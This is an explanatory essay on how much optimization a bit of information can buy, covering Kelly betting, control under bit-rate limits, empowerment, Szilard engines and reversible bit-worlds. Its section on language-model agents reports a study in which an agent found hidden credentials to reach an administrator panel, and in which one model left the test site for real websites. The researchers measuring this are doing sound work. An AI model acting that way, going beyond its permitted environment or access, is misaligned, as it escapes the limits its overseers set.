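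The one-for-one rule depends on the agent being able to divide its wealth among bets, as well as on measuring growth by its logarithm. Suppose a safe has a one-bit combination. A correct guess multiplies the agent's wealth by 2^20, and a wrong guess leaves it unchanged. With a single guess, the expected base-2 logarithm of the growth factor is 10 without the combination and 20 with it, so one bit adds 10. Now suppose the agent can stake half its wealth on each combination, and the safe multiplies the stake on the correct one by 2^20. The agent is then certain to multiply its wealth by 2^19, and learning the combination adds only 1 to the logarithm. For this reason, Kelly lists the ability to vary the amount bet in different categories as an essential requirement, along with reinvestment.

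### The most utility from a given number of bits

The value of a bit in the earlier guessing problems depended on which signal the agent happened to have. In 1965, Ruslan Stratonovich considered how much utility an agent could get from I bits if it could use the best possible signal of that size. His function is

U(I) = max E[u(A,O)], subject to I(A;O) ≤ I,

where the maximum is over policies. The value of I bits is then V(I) = U(I) − U(0). *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) also describes two stricter versions of the function, in which the action must be a deterministic function of the hidden variable. One limits the entropy of the action, and the other limits the number of different actions.

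We can compute U(I) by hand for an agent that earns 1 for correctly guessing a hidden bit and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability that the bit is 1, and let U be the probability that the guess is right. Anyone who knows the guess and whether it was right also knows the hidden bit, so H(O|A) is at most h(U). Therefore

I(A;O) ≥ h(p) − h(U).

The two sides are equal if both guesses are right equally often when the agent makes them. The best accuracy for I bits is the solution U of h(U) = h(p) − I that lies above one half. *Data, Information and its Value* (Belavkin, 2024) gives a more general form of this formula and uses it to find the highest possible accuracy for forecasting whether Bitcoin's price will rise or fall.

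| Bits of information | Value if the hidden bit is fair | Value if it is 1 one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.184 | 0.029 |
| 0.469 | 0.379 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

When the hidden bit has a 10% chance of being 1, guessing it with 95% accuracy requires at least 0.183 bits of information. The sensor that achieves this minimum detects only 53% of the 1s and mistakes only 0.3% of the 0s for 1s. A sensor that is right 95% of the time for both values gives the same accuracy but provides 0.298 bits.

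Belavkin also shows how to find the marginal value of information. In this problem, a guess under the best policy is e^β times as likely to be right as wrong, and the marginal value is 1/β units of utility per nat. When the hidden bit is biased, the odds of guessing right are already 9 to 1 at I = 0, so β = ln 9 and the first small amount of information is worth about 0.32 units of utility per bit. For a fair bit, β starts at 0, so the marginal value is infinite at I = 0.

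The marginal value never rises as I increases, because an agent that chooses at random between two policies gets the average of their utilities, while its actions carry at most the average of their information. Whitmeyer proved a similar result for other measures of information. The marginal value at zero information is positive if the agent always gets the best signal of a given size, and almost always zero if it gets the worst.

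This explains the apparent conflict with Radner and Stiglitz better than *The Value of Information in Economic Contexts* (Behringer and Belavkin, 2025) does. That paper attributes Radner and Stiglitz's result to the cost of obtaining information, but Chade and Schlee leave that cost out of their value function, and the marginal value of information at zero is still zero.

For larger problems, *An Algorithm for Computing the Stratonovich's Value of Information* (2022) describes a numerical method that alternates between finding the best policy for given overall action frequencies and updating those frequencies to match the policy.

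Signals that provide the same number of bits on average can differ greatly in how much they help an agent. Suppose an agent has one try at opening a safe whose combination is 50 random binary digits. An informant who always reveals the first 25 digits provides 25 bits, and the agent opens the safe about one time in 34 million. An informant who reveals the whole combination half the time and nothing otherwise also provides 25 bits on average, but the agent opens the safe about half the time.

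## Observing and acting repeatedly

In most of the earlier examples, the agent observes once and acts once. A driver or a thermostat instead gets a little information at every step. Any error left after one step carries over to the next, so the effects of a small shortage of information can build up over time.

Control theorists study this problem with systems that move away from their target unless something corrects them, such as a broom balanced on a fingertip. Let X be the distance from the target. At each step the system multiplies X by a growth factor g, the controller adds a correction U, and the world adds noise N:

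next X = gX + U + N.

A sensor measures X exactly but can send the controller only R bits per step. According to *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016), the first results on this problem showed that the controller can keep X within fixed limits only if R is greater than log₂ g, a result known as the data-rate theorem.

### A system that triples its error

Suppose g = 3, so that log₂ g is about 1.585 bits, and the noise can take any value in an interval of width W. Let Δ be the width of the range in which X might lie, as far as the controller knows, just before each message arrives. A one-bit message can tell the controller which half of the range X is in. The system then triples the width of that half, and the noise adds W:

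next Δ = (3/2)Δ + W.

The controller's correction moves the range toward the target but does not make it narrower, so the uncertainty grows by at least half at every step. With two bits, the message picks out a quarter of the range instead:

next Δ = (3/4)Δ + W.

This has a steady value of Δ = 4W, so the controller can keep X within 2W of the target forever. The table starts from Δ = W.

| Possible messages per step | Bits per step | Δ after 10 steps | Δ after 50 steps |
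|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 88,573W | 10²⁴W |
| 2 | 1 | 171W | 1,900,000,000W |
| 3 | 1.585 | 11W | 51W |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8W | 4W |
| 8 | 3 | 1.6W | 1.6W |

The controller that gets one bit fails with any code, because no matter how the sensor divides the range between two messages, at least one of them leaves half of the range or more.

The second bit turns failure into success because it makes Δ shrink instead of grow, but the one-for-one rule for entropy still holds. Apart from the noise, the logarithm of Δ changes by log₂ 3 − R at each step, so it rises by 0.585 bits when R = 1 and falls by 0.415 bits when R = 2, a difference of exactly one bit. After 50 steps, the range is about 2²⁹ times as wide with one bit per step as with two, and the two-bit controller has received 50 more bits.

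### Between one bit and two

If the sensor has the same number of possible messages at every step, that number must be greater than g. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proved that the smallest whole number above g is always enough, so a system that triples needs four messages. With three messages, or exactly log₂ 3 bits, Δ grows by W at every step, as the table shows.

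A sensor that can vary its rate needs fewer bits per step on average. Nair and Evans showed that an average rate of about log₂ g is enough. Suppose the sensor repeatedly sends two bits, two bits and one bit, for an average of 1.67. Over three steps, the system multiplies Δ by 27 and the messages divide it by 32, so the range stays bounded, although its width reaches 23.2W at one point in each cycle. If the sensor instead alternates between one bit and two, the average is 1.5. Over two steps, the system multiplies Δ by 9 and the messages divide it by only 8, so the controller fails.

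Tatikonda and Mitter extended the theorem to systems with several dimensions. The controller needs at least as many bits per step as the sum of log₂ g over the independent directions in which errors grow. If errors triple in one direction, double in a second and halve in a third, it needs at least 1.585 + 1 = 2.585 bits per step. The shrinking direction requires no bits, but it does not reduce the number needed for the others.

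The theorem can fail if the noise has a simple pattern. Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* mentions a system with g = 4 whose noise is always +1 or −1. The formula requires two bits, but one is enough if the controller knows the starting point. It can then learn each noise value from a single bit and cancel its effect exactly.

If the noise has no upper limit, a shock will eventually take X far outside the range that the sensor's messages cover. Kostina and colleagues showed that one bit per step is still enough for any g below 2, as long as very large shocks are rare enough. Most of the time, the bit gives the sign of X. At scheduled moments, it instead indicates whether X is still inside the expected range. If X is outside that range, the controller stops acting while the sensor tests larger and larger ranges until it finds X again.

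### Unreliable and late messages

When messages can get lost, we can't reliably tell from the average number of bits whether a controller can keep the system stable. Sahai and Mitter consider a system with g = 3/2 and a link that delivers the exact value of X half the time and nothing otherwise. The link has infinite capacity, because a real number can hold any number of bits, but no controller using it can keep the average of X² bounded. A run of k lost messages has probability 2^(−k), but it multiplies the square of an error by 2.25^k. Since 2.25/2 is greater than 1, longer runs contribute more to the average even though they are rarer. The average of |X| stays bounded, because 1.5/2 is less than 1.

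A link that reliably delivers one bit per step does better. If the noise has width 1, the controller can keep X within 2 of the target by learning only the sign of X at each step.

Sahai and Mitter therefore replace ordinary capacity with "anytime capacity", which also accounts for how quickly the receiver's errors about old bits disappear. To keep the average of X² bounded, the chance that bits d steps old still contain an error must fall about as fast as g^(−2d).

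This requirement applies only to someone who has to act. Suppose a controller with a good link keeps the system stable while an onlooker watches X over the link that loses half its messages. If the onlooker guesses zero whenever nothing arrives, the average squared error stays bounded. The onlooker's mistakes don't affect the system, whereas a controller's mistakes grow.

A fixed delay is much less harmful than random losses. In the system that triples, a controller that gets two bits per step but receives each message one step late must allow for one more tripling and one more step of noise. This widens the range from 4W to 3 × 4W + W = 13W. A two-step delay widens it to 40W, but the controller still needs only two bits per step.

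### When the past is useless

Late information remains useful here because the system's position at one step largely determines its position at the next. Late information does not help in a memoryless channel, where the states are independent. In Jafar's channel with about a million even and a million odd inputs, knowing the current state when transmitting raises the capacity from 10.5 bits per use to 20, but learning each state just after transmitting leaves the capacity at 10.5.

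Old information becomes useful if the state tends to persist, though its value declines with age. Suppose the channel's state stays the same from one use to the next with probability 0.9. A sender that knows the previous state can choose inputs that will get through if the state hasn't changed, so it can transmit at least 0.9 × 20 = 18 bits per use.

| What the sender knows | Bits per use |
|---|---|
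| The present state | 20 |
| The state 1 use ago | at least 18 |
| The state 2 uses ago | at least 16.4 |
| The state 5 uses ago | at least 13.3 |
| The state 10 uses ago | at least 11.1 |
| Nothing | between 10.5 and 11 |

The past can also matter in a memoryless channel if there is more than one receiver. *Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) points to a surprising result of this kind by Maddah-Ali and Tse. In a simple example, a sender broadcasts packets to two receivers, Alice and Bob, who each miss half of them at random. If a packet meant for Alice reaches only Bob, a packet meant for Bob reaches only Alice, and the sender learns this afterward, it can broadcast the exclusive-or of the two packets. Alice and Bob can each combine this with the packet they stored to recover the one they missed, so a single transmission delivers both missing packets.

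### Not knowing what an action will do

One bit about the present can be just as valuable in control. Suppose a controller sees X exactly, but each push has an even chance of going in the intended direction or the opposite one. A push of size U changes the average of X² to X² + U², so the controller does best by not pushing, and X grows without bound in any system with g above 1. If the controller learns in advance whether each push will be reversed, which takes one bit per step, it can return X to zero every time, whatever the growth factor. Learning this afterward doesn't help, because the controller can already work it out from how X moved.

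Ranade and Sahai found a subtler example, in which the strength of each push is uncertain. They write the strength in binary and use a simplified arithmetic without carrying. If the controller knows the first and third digits of the strength but no others, it can be sure of cancelling only one binary digit of the error per step, which is enough for a system that doubles each step. If it also learns the second digit, it can cancel three digits per step, which is enough for a system that grows eightfold. One bit of information therefore adds two bits of tolerable growth, because the third digit is useless until the controller knows the second. If the controller had also known the 20 digits after the third, learning the second would have added 22 bits.

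Such gains are not typical. Ranade and Sahai calculated the value of successive bits about a push whose strength is uniformly distributed. In one case, the first bit was worth less than the second bit and less than one bit of growth. As the controller learned more, each additional bit tended to be worth one bit of growth.

### Fixed plans and reactions in a grid world

We can also measure the benefit of feedback by comparing the empowerment of agents that follow a fixed sequence of actions with the empowerment of agents that react along the way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that the agents that react never have less empowerment. Likewise, sighted capacity is never smaller than blind capacity.

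In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) trained two kinds of agent in simulated grids. One kind saw where it was at every step, and the other had to commit to a plan at the start. Both could move in four directions or stay put, and after each step the environment pushed them in a random direction. The paper estimates how many different final states each kind could reliably reach. The last column of the table converts the ratio of the two numbers to bits.

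| Grid | Steps | States reached with a fixed plan | States reached by reacting | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 6 × 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| Open, 6 × 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Open, 10 × 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| Open, 10 × 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 | 1.9 |
| Four rooms, 9 × 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 1.8 |
| Four rooms, 15 × 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 2.5 |
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 | 3.3 |

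The gains are small compared with the information available. A position on the largest grid can take more than 9 bits to specify, and the agent saw its position at every step, but this feedback added only 3.3 bits of optimization power in total. The agent could have predicted most of each observation from the previous one.

The figures describe what trained agents achieved, which may be less than what was possible. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) later showed that the training method is biased in random environments, which can keep it from reaching maximum empowerment.

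Gregor and colleagues also designed a more dangerous grid, laid out like a chessboard. On squares of one color the agent can safely move only left or right, and on the other color only up or down. Any other action sends it to a corner where it is likely to be stuck for a long time. Even a correct move sometimes leaves the agent where it was. When that happens, an agent following a fixed plan loses track of which color it is on, and its next move is wrong. If a tenth of correct moves failed this way, for example, a plan of 20 moves would avoid the corner only 13.5% of the time. Observing one bit per step, the color of the current square, would be enough for the agent to always avoid the corner.

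In the open part of this grid, longer plans gave the agent less empowerment, so an agent that tried to maximize this kind of empowerment would stay in a safe corridor. Gregor and colleagues found that empowerment grows roughly with the square of the number of steps for agents that react to what they observe, so the same goal would lead those agents into the open part.

*Active Inference* (2026) proposes the general hypothesis that actions which reduce an agent's uncertainty lead to states of higher empowerment. This is true in the dangerous grid, but it cannot be true in every environment. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) describes an agent that sees an n-bit variable perfectly but has zero empowerment because its actions do nothing. Another agent never sees the variable but has m bits of empowerment because it can set m unrelated bits however it likes. Observation adds empowerment only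 if it gives the agent information about what its actions will do.

Abel and colleagues found a limit on how much an agent can both respond to its environment and influence it. They define an agent's "plasticity" as the directed information from its observations to its actions. Empowerment is measured in the opposite direction, from actions to observations. Over any period, the sum of plasticity and empowerment cannot exceed a bound that depends on the period and on the possible actions and observations.

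The exclusive-or environment illustrates this tradeoff. An agent that copies the hidden bit has 1 bit of plasticity, but the outcome is always 0, so its action provides no information about the outcome. If the agent instead chooses its action to produce a randomly assigned outcome, the action provides 1 bit of information about the outcome given the hidden bit, but none about the hidden bit. Its plasticity is then zero, even though it must observe the hidden bit to succeed. An agent with low plasticity may therefore still be using its observations.

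### Language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies these ideas to AI systems that browse websites and use software tools. It estimates "effective empowerment", the mutual information between an agent's next action and a randomly chosen later state, given the present state. This quantity depends on how the agent actually behaves, so it is not a capacity, which would assume the best possible distribution of actions.

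Many different sentences can describe the same state, so counting how often each action leads to each state works poorly with text. The method instead turns each observation and action into a list of numbers and trains neural networks to pick out the true later observation from a set of decoys. One score uses the present observation and the action, while another uses the observation alone. The average difference between them estimates how much the action reveals about the future.

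Song and colleagues first tested the method on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. Remembering more of the past helped the agents. In the Tower of Hanoi, access to its previous three steps raised an agent's estimated empowerment from about 0.3 bits to 0.4. Removing the instruction to reason before acting lowered it from 0.29 bits to 0.09.

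On a set of web-browsing tasks, higher estimates correlated with better performance for three of the four types of website, with rank correlations from 0.83 to 0.94. There was no clear relationship for the fourth, a shopping site, possibly because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than finding the right page.

Some models had high estimates because of their mistakes. One model often left the test site for real websites, which gave it many new states to visit but did not help with its task. In a retail customer service test, the weakest models had the highest estimates because they made many different invalid requests and got a different error message for each.

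Song and colleagues tested an agent on a task similar to opening a lock. They changed a shopping site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and use them to log in to the administrator's panel. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember one previous step, but it never logged in without that memory.

Entering valid credentials raised the estimate, which averaged 0.268 bits for valid entries and −0.094 for invalid ones. For passwords alone, the averages were 0.154 bits for valid entries and −0.112 for invalid ones. The difference for usernames was not statistically significant, which makes sense because a username doesn't give access without the password. The negative values come from errors in the approximation, so the ranking of valid above invalid entries is more reliable than the sizes of the numbers.

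Even with a perfect estimate, the number would not measure how much the password unlocks. Suppose an agent types the right password three times in four, and what it sees later depends only on whether it got in. A correct entry makes each later page behind the login 4/3 times as likely as it was before the agent typed. The entry therefore scores log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits, however many pages the login opens.

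This example follows from the general limit that effective empowerment cannot exceed the entropy of the action. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses this limit to train a writing assistant that fills in text a person was almost certain to write anyway and leaves the less predictable choices to the person. By the same limit, if an agent always types its password correctly, its effective empowerment falls to zero at the login page, even though logging in gives it control of the whole panel.

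## Physical costs of turning information into order

In the password counterexample, an agent freely sets a million bits of action, and a wrong guess erases the whole message. Physical systems do not behave like this. Their microscopic laws are reversible, so information never disappears completely, and by the second law of thermodynamics the total entropy of a closed system does not fall. The commenter who thought locks were artificial compared an observing agent to Maxwell's demon and wondered whether the one-for-one rule might hold in environments that obey such laws.

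### Szilard's engine

In 1929, Leo Szilard reduced Maxwell's demon to an engine with a single molecule. As de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves describe in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025), the molecule moves in a box that stays at the temperature T of its surroundings. The agent finds out which half of the box contains the molecule and puts a partition in the middle. The molecule then pushes the partition into the empty half, which lifts a weight, and heat from the surroundings replaces the energy the molecule loses. The molecule can then be anywhere in the box again, and the cycle can start over.

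A single molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Doubling its volume slowly therefore yields

kT ln 2

of work. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules for one bit of information. Lifting a one-gram weight by one centimeter would take about 34 million billion cycles.

An imperfect sensor yields less. Suppose it names the correct half only 90% of the time. If the agent let the partition move all the way, one cycle in ten would require squeezing the molecule into no space at all, which takes unlimited work. The agent should instead stop the partition when the side that the sensor named fills 90% of the box. The molecule's space then grows by a factor of 1.8 when the reading is right and shrinks to a fifth when it is wrong. In units of kT ln 2, the average work is

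0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.531.

This is the same calculation that gives the growth rate for Kelly's gambler with a 90% reliable tip, and the result again equals the number of bits the agent receives.

### The cost of measuring and erasing

If the cycle had no other effect, the engine would turn heat from its surroundings entirely into work, which the second law forbids. Szilard realized that entropy must increase somewhere in the cycle but did not identify where. In 1951, Léon Brillouin argued that the measurement itself requires energy. According to *Temperature as Joules per Bit* (2024), Rolf Landauer correctly identified erasing information as the step that requires energy in 1961.

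After each cycle, the agent's memory still contains a record of where the molecule was. To reuse the memory, the agent has to reset it to a standard state, whatever it contains, which merges two possible states into one. Since the underlying laws are reversible, the difference between the two states has to be preserved elsewhere, and it passes into the surroundings as at least kT ln 2 of heat. Erasing the bit therefore takes at least as much work as the engine gained from it.

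However, the work can go into recording a bit instead of erasing it. *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing* (Sagawa and Ueda, 2008) describes a memory made of a particle in a box with two unequal compartments. The particle represents 0 in the larger compartment, which takes up four-fifths of the box, and 1 in the smaller one. If both records are equally likely, erasing them takes no work on average. But recording a 1 means squeezing the particle from the larger compartment into one a quarter of the size, which takes kT ln 4 of work. This happens half the time, so recording takes kT ln 2 on average.

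Only the sum of the two costs has a fixed lower limit:

work to measure + work to erase ≥ kT·I,

where I is the mutual information between the memory and the system it measures, in nats. An agent can shift the cost between the two steps by changing the shape of its memory, but it cannot avoid it.

### A limit on what feedback can add

The work that a system at constant temperature can supply is limited by its free energy, F = U − TS, where U is its energy and S is its entropy in physical units. Without any measurement, the most work anyone can extract is the drop in free energy, −ΔF. In *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, Sagawa and Ueda (2007) proved that an agent that measures the system and acts on the result can extract at most

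−ΔF + kT·I.

Their proof covers quantum systems, but the idea is easier to see in the classical case. A measurement that does not disturb the system leaves its average energy unchanged and lowers its average entropy by the mutual information I. This raises the free energy available to the agent by kT·I. Once the agent knows the result, it carries out a fixed procedure on the system, and the ordinary second law limits how much work it can extract from this larger supply of free energy.

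Szilard's engine reaches the limit, because ΔF is zero over a full cycle and the agent extracts kT ln 2 of work from its one bit. In general, an agent can reach the limit only if the state after feedback no longer depends on what it measured. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem has a similar condition, that the final state should carry no information about the agent's action.

Because the inequality includes the term −ΔF, a few bits can release far more energy than the second term alone allows. Suppose a battery holds 10,000 joules behind a lock with a random 50-bit password. At room temperature, the second term allows only 1.4 × 10^(−19) joules for the 50 bits. An agent that types the password still gets 10,000 joules, nearly all of it from the first term.

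That first term is the most work that any physical process, including drilling through the lock, could extract without information. An agent that can only press keys extracts far less without the password, and the inequality does not limit how much the password helps that agent. The one-for-one rule therefore holds for physical systems when the only source of energy is heat at a single temperature, but not when someone has already stored energy that a few bits can release.

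*The Work Capacity of Channels with Memory* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of limit to an agent that alternates between acting and observing. In the paper's model, actions and observations are symbols from the same alphabet, and the symbols store no energy. The agent extracts work by receiving symbols it can predict and sending symbols that are random given its memory. With two symbols, it can extract at most kT ln 2 per round. If the environment ignores the agent and produces independent bits that are 1 a tenth of the time, the agent can extract at most 0.531 kT ln 2 per round.

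In such an environment, the agent should predict as well as it can and forget its own actions. These two goals conflict when actions affect later observations. For example, if the environment repeats each action back, an agent that remembers its action can predict the observation perfectly, but the action is then no longer random given its memory. The two effects cancel, so the agent gains nothing. Fiderer and colleagues found that the agents that predict best generally do not extract the most work.

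### Engines in the laboratory

In *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron* (2014), Koski, Maisi and colleagues built an engine from two tiny metal islands at about 0.1 degrees above absolute zero. An extra electron was equally likely to be on either island. A detector measured which island held it, and a rapid change in voltage trapped it there. As the voltage slowly returned to its starting value, heat made the electron jump between the islands, and the engine converted some of this heat into work.

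Over 2,944 cycles, the engine extracted an average of 0.75 kT ln 2 per bit. Cycles in which the feedback worked correctly gave about 0.9 kT ln 2. In the others, the voltage pushed the electron into a high-energy state, and the electron then lost that energy as heat.

Koski and colleagues also calculated what would happen if they changed the voltage without looking. Half the cycles would go wrong, and running the engine would require an average of 1.55 kT ln 2 of work. Using the bit therefore yielded 2.3 kT ln 2 more work than taking the same actions blindly. This does not break Sagawa and Ueda's limit, because a blind agent can do better by leaving the engine alone, which requires no work. Using the bit yielded 0.75 kT ln 2 more work than that policy.

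*Piston-Like Information Engine I* (2025) reports an engine with many particles. A camera watches small particles suspended in liquid, and whenever a region next to one wall is empty, the wall moves inward without pushing anything. The compressed particles can then do work as they spread out again.

If the particles do not interact, the work available from each compression is kT ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the region is empty. In units of kT ln 2, this is log₂(1/p), the number of bits gained by finding the region empty. A larger region gives more work but is empty less often. The average work per measurement is highest when p = 1/e, or about 37%, which matches the maximum observed in the experiment. The average is then about 0.53 kT ln 2, although each measurement provides about 0.95 bits on average. The engine falls short of the limit because it does not use the information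 that the region is occupied.

Other engines can exceed the usual limit of kT ln 2 of work per bit. In *Mechanical work extraction from an error-prone active dynamic Szilard engine*, Cocconi, Malgaretti and Stark (2025) found this to be true of an engine whose single particle propels itself. The particle uses up its own energy supply, so the measurement helps the engine collect energy that did not come from random heat, much as the password does for the battery.

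### A world made of bits

The forum author dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, asked what a lock would require in a world with reversible laws. The world is a string of N bits, and a fixed, reversible rule turns each state into the next. Parts of the string have different roles:

- The agent can set the bits of an action region however it likes.
- It knows the bits of an observation region but cannot change them.
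- It wants to write its goal into a target region.
- Two fuel regions start out filled with 0s and 1s respectively.

The rule is a list of simple operations called Fredkin gates. Each gate acts on three bits and swaps the second and third if the first is 1. Each bit is specified by an address of L bits, where L is log₂ N rounded up, so describing a gate takes 3L bits.

The smallest lock compares two bits, b₁ and b₂, and swaps two others, b₃ and b₄, if they match. It has to swap them because copying b₃ onto b₄ would destroy the old value of b₄, and a reversible rule cannot do that. The lock also uses two fuel bits, f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1, and has three gates:

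1. If b₁ is 1, swap f₁ and f₂.
2. If b₂ is 1, swap f₁ and f₂.
3. If f₂ is 1, swap b₃ and b₄.

| b₁ | b₂ | f₁ and f₂ after gate 1 | f₁ and f₂ after gate 2 | Effect of gate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | swaps b₃ and b₄ |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | swaps b₃ and b₄ |

If b₁ is an action bit and b₂ is an observed bit, an agent that sees b₂ can always open the lock. Describing the three gates takes 9L bits. In a world of a billion bits, L is 30, so describing a lock that controls a single bit of the target takes 270 bits.

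According to dr s, the lock uses up its two fuel bits, because they look random afterward. This is true for someone who does not know whether b₁ and b₂ matched, but an agent that made them match knows that the fuel bits are still 0 and 1 and can reuse them. Repeating the first two gates after the third would also restore the fuel in every case, but would lengthen the description to 15L bits. The comparison itself therefore need not use up any fuel.

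The fuel that a lock cannot do without is in the message. Let R be everything in the string outside the target Y. A reversible rule leaves the entropy of the whole string, H(Y) + H(R) − I(Y;R), unchanged. It follows that

drop in H(Y) = rise in H(R) + drop in I(Y;R).

Each bit of order in the target must therefore come either from information that the rest of the world had about the target or from disorder that moves into the rest of the world. Szilard's engine uses information about the molecule. A lock that writes a million-bit message over random bits has no information about those bits, so it must move all million of them elsewhere. In this model, they end up in the action region, where the message used to be.

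Before sending another message, the agent has to clear the action region. At room temperature, clearing a million bits takes at least 2.9 × 10^(−15) joules. This is a kind of one-for-one rule between the order the agent creates and the order it uses up, and it does not involve the 50 bits of the password.

### When some of the rules are unknown

An agent may not know every gate. Suppose a fraction u of the gates is unknown, and the agent's plan depends on n of the world's N bits. Each unknown gate has about an n/N chance of changing one of those bits. If t is the number of gates that have acted so far, then

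dn/dt = −un/N,

so the number of bits the agent can still rely on falls exponentially:

n(t) = n(0)e^(−ut/N).

In a world of a million bits with 1% of the gates unknown, the agent loses track of half of its bits after about 69 million gates. If 10% are unknown, this takes about 6.9 million gates.

Knowing all the rules would slow the loss but not stop it. Whenever a gate makes a known bit depend on an unknown one, the agent becomes uncertain about the result. A plan that relies on a long chain of events therefore needs either a well-isolated environment or new observations along the way.

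In the end, dr s concluded that there is no limit on how much optimization one observed bit can add, even in a reversible world. In practice, the agent needs fuel and knowledge of the rules, and the world must already contain the lock.

### Knowledge of laws and knowledge of the state

Some participants in the discussion thought that an agent's knowledge of the rules should count as observation. If it did, the one-for-one rule might still hold, because it takes 270 bits to describe a lock that controls one bit.

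The one-for-one rule fails even if we count knowledge of the rules, as long as a short description covers them. Suppose the rules also include a gate with four addresses, which swaps two bits if two others are both 1. In a world of a billion bits, listing a million such gates takes 120 million bits, far more than the million bits they move. But if the gates act on two consecutive stretches of the string, we can describe them all as a loop with four addresses and the length of the stretch, which takes about 140 bits. Even with a second loop to check a 50-bit password, a few hundred bits are enough to control a million.

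Real laws of nature, such as those behind the Haber process, are regular in this way. The commenter who wanted to count the experiments behind a law conceded that their results contain less information than the law's applications, unless each application counts as another test of the law. If applications do count, the knowledge behind a law would always exceed what people do with it, but this makes the rule true by definition, so it no longer limits what anyone can do.

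The earlier example of the game account with a 40-bit password raises the same issue. The critic who wanted to count a thief's knowledge of the game supposed that the account was worth 1,000 bits of optimization. The reply was that the game's full source code and the login would together contain more than 1,000 bits, but the thief does not need to know the source code.

The thief also has to learn the game only once. A hundred similar accounts would take 4,000 bits of logins and provide 100,000 bits of optimization, so knowledge of the game becomes a smaller share of the information needed with each theft. Counting that knowledge raises the total for the first account, but each further bit of login still provides 25 bits of optimization.

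Wentworth suggested looking for a limit on the whole world instead. A lock might give an agent great power over one part of the world without giving it much power over the world as a whole. One could try to prove this by limiting the mutual information between the agent's policy π and the world, including the agent. But the world then contains a record of the policy, so

I(π;world) = H(π),

whatever the agent observes or does. Wentworth did not know how to get a useful limit from this.

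Reversible laws make the problem harder because the world's final state determines its initial state, including the agent's goal. Someone who could see the entire final state could work out the goal even if the agent had done nothing. A useful limit therefore has to leave out part of the final state, such as the agent's memory. A lock can then concentrate the agent's influence on the rest.

### How much survival a bit can buy

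In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) measure the value of information by how much it helps a system keep existing. They define a system's viability as the negative of its entropy, because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a living thing's parts keep it alive. For the bacterium *E. coli*, they cite an estimate of about one arrangement in 2^46,000,000.

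One way to measure the value of a system's information is to compare its later viability with what it would have been if the correlations between the system and its surroundings had been scrambled at the start. Moving rocks between fields hardly affects how long they last, so a rock's information about its field has almost no value. A bird moved away from the forest where it hid its food may starve, so its information about that forest is valuable. The value can also be negative, as for a bacterium that detects food and swims away from it.

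Dividing this value by the mutual information between the system and its surroundings gives what Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the thermodynamic multiplier:

(entropy with scrambled information − entropy with actual information) / mutual information.

Acquiring a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work, and the same amount of work could have lowered the system's entropy by one bit directly. If the multiplier is above 1, the bit therefore allows a larger reduction in entropy than that minimum work could have produced directly.

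For example, a simulated agent starts in the middle of a row of five places. One contains food, and the agent knows which, so it has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information. It can eat if it gets within one place of the food, and if it goes too long without eating, it enters a high-entropy "death" state. After five steps, the information has lowered the agent's entropy by 22.1 bits, a multiplier of about 9.5.

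Some of that information is useless. If the food is in one of the three middle places, the agent can eat at once and does not need to know which one. It needs only to distinguish the two ends from each other and from the middle, which takes 1.37 bits. Each useful bit is therefore worth about 16 bits of viability.

Low entropy is an imperfect measure of survival because a system can be in a very predictable state without being alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so the measure would not register one turning into the other. They also discuss using the probability of staying alive instead, but this requires knowing exactly which states count as alive.

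The multiplier can be enormous when a bit leads to a large store of energy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger that contains a million joules of free energy and is in one of two places, and an animal with time to visit only one. Knowing which place to visit gains the animal 500,000 joules on average. At room temperature, this is enough to lower its entropy by about 1.7 × 10^26 bits. A real animal uses far more than kT ln 2 of energy to acquire each bit, but even if it used a billion times that minimum, it would gain about 1.7 × 10^17 times as much energy as it used.

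## What an agent's performance reveals about its information

Most of the earlier results give limits on what an agent can achieve, given what it observes. We can also reason in the other direction and ask how much a system must know if it reliably steers the world toward particular outcomes.

A broader version of this question is whether anything that reliably brings about particular outcomes must contain a model of its environment and use it to choose its actions. Researchers in agent foundations call this the agent structure problem. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) follows Wentworth in using "selection theorem" for a proof that derives something about an agent's internal structure from how well it performs.

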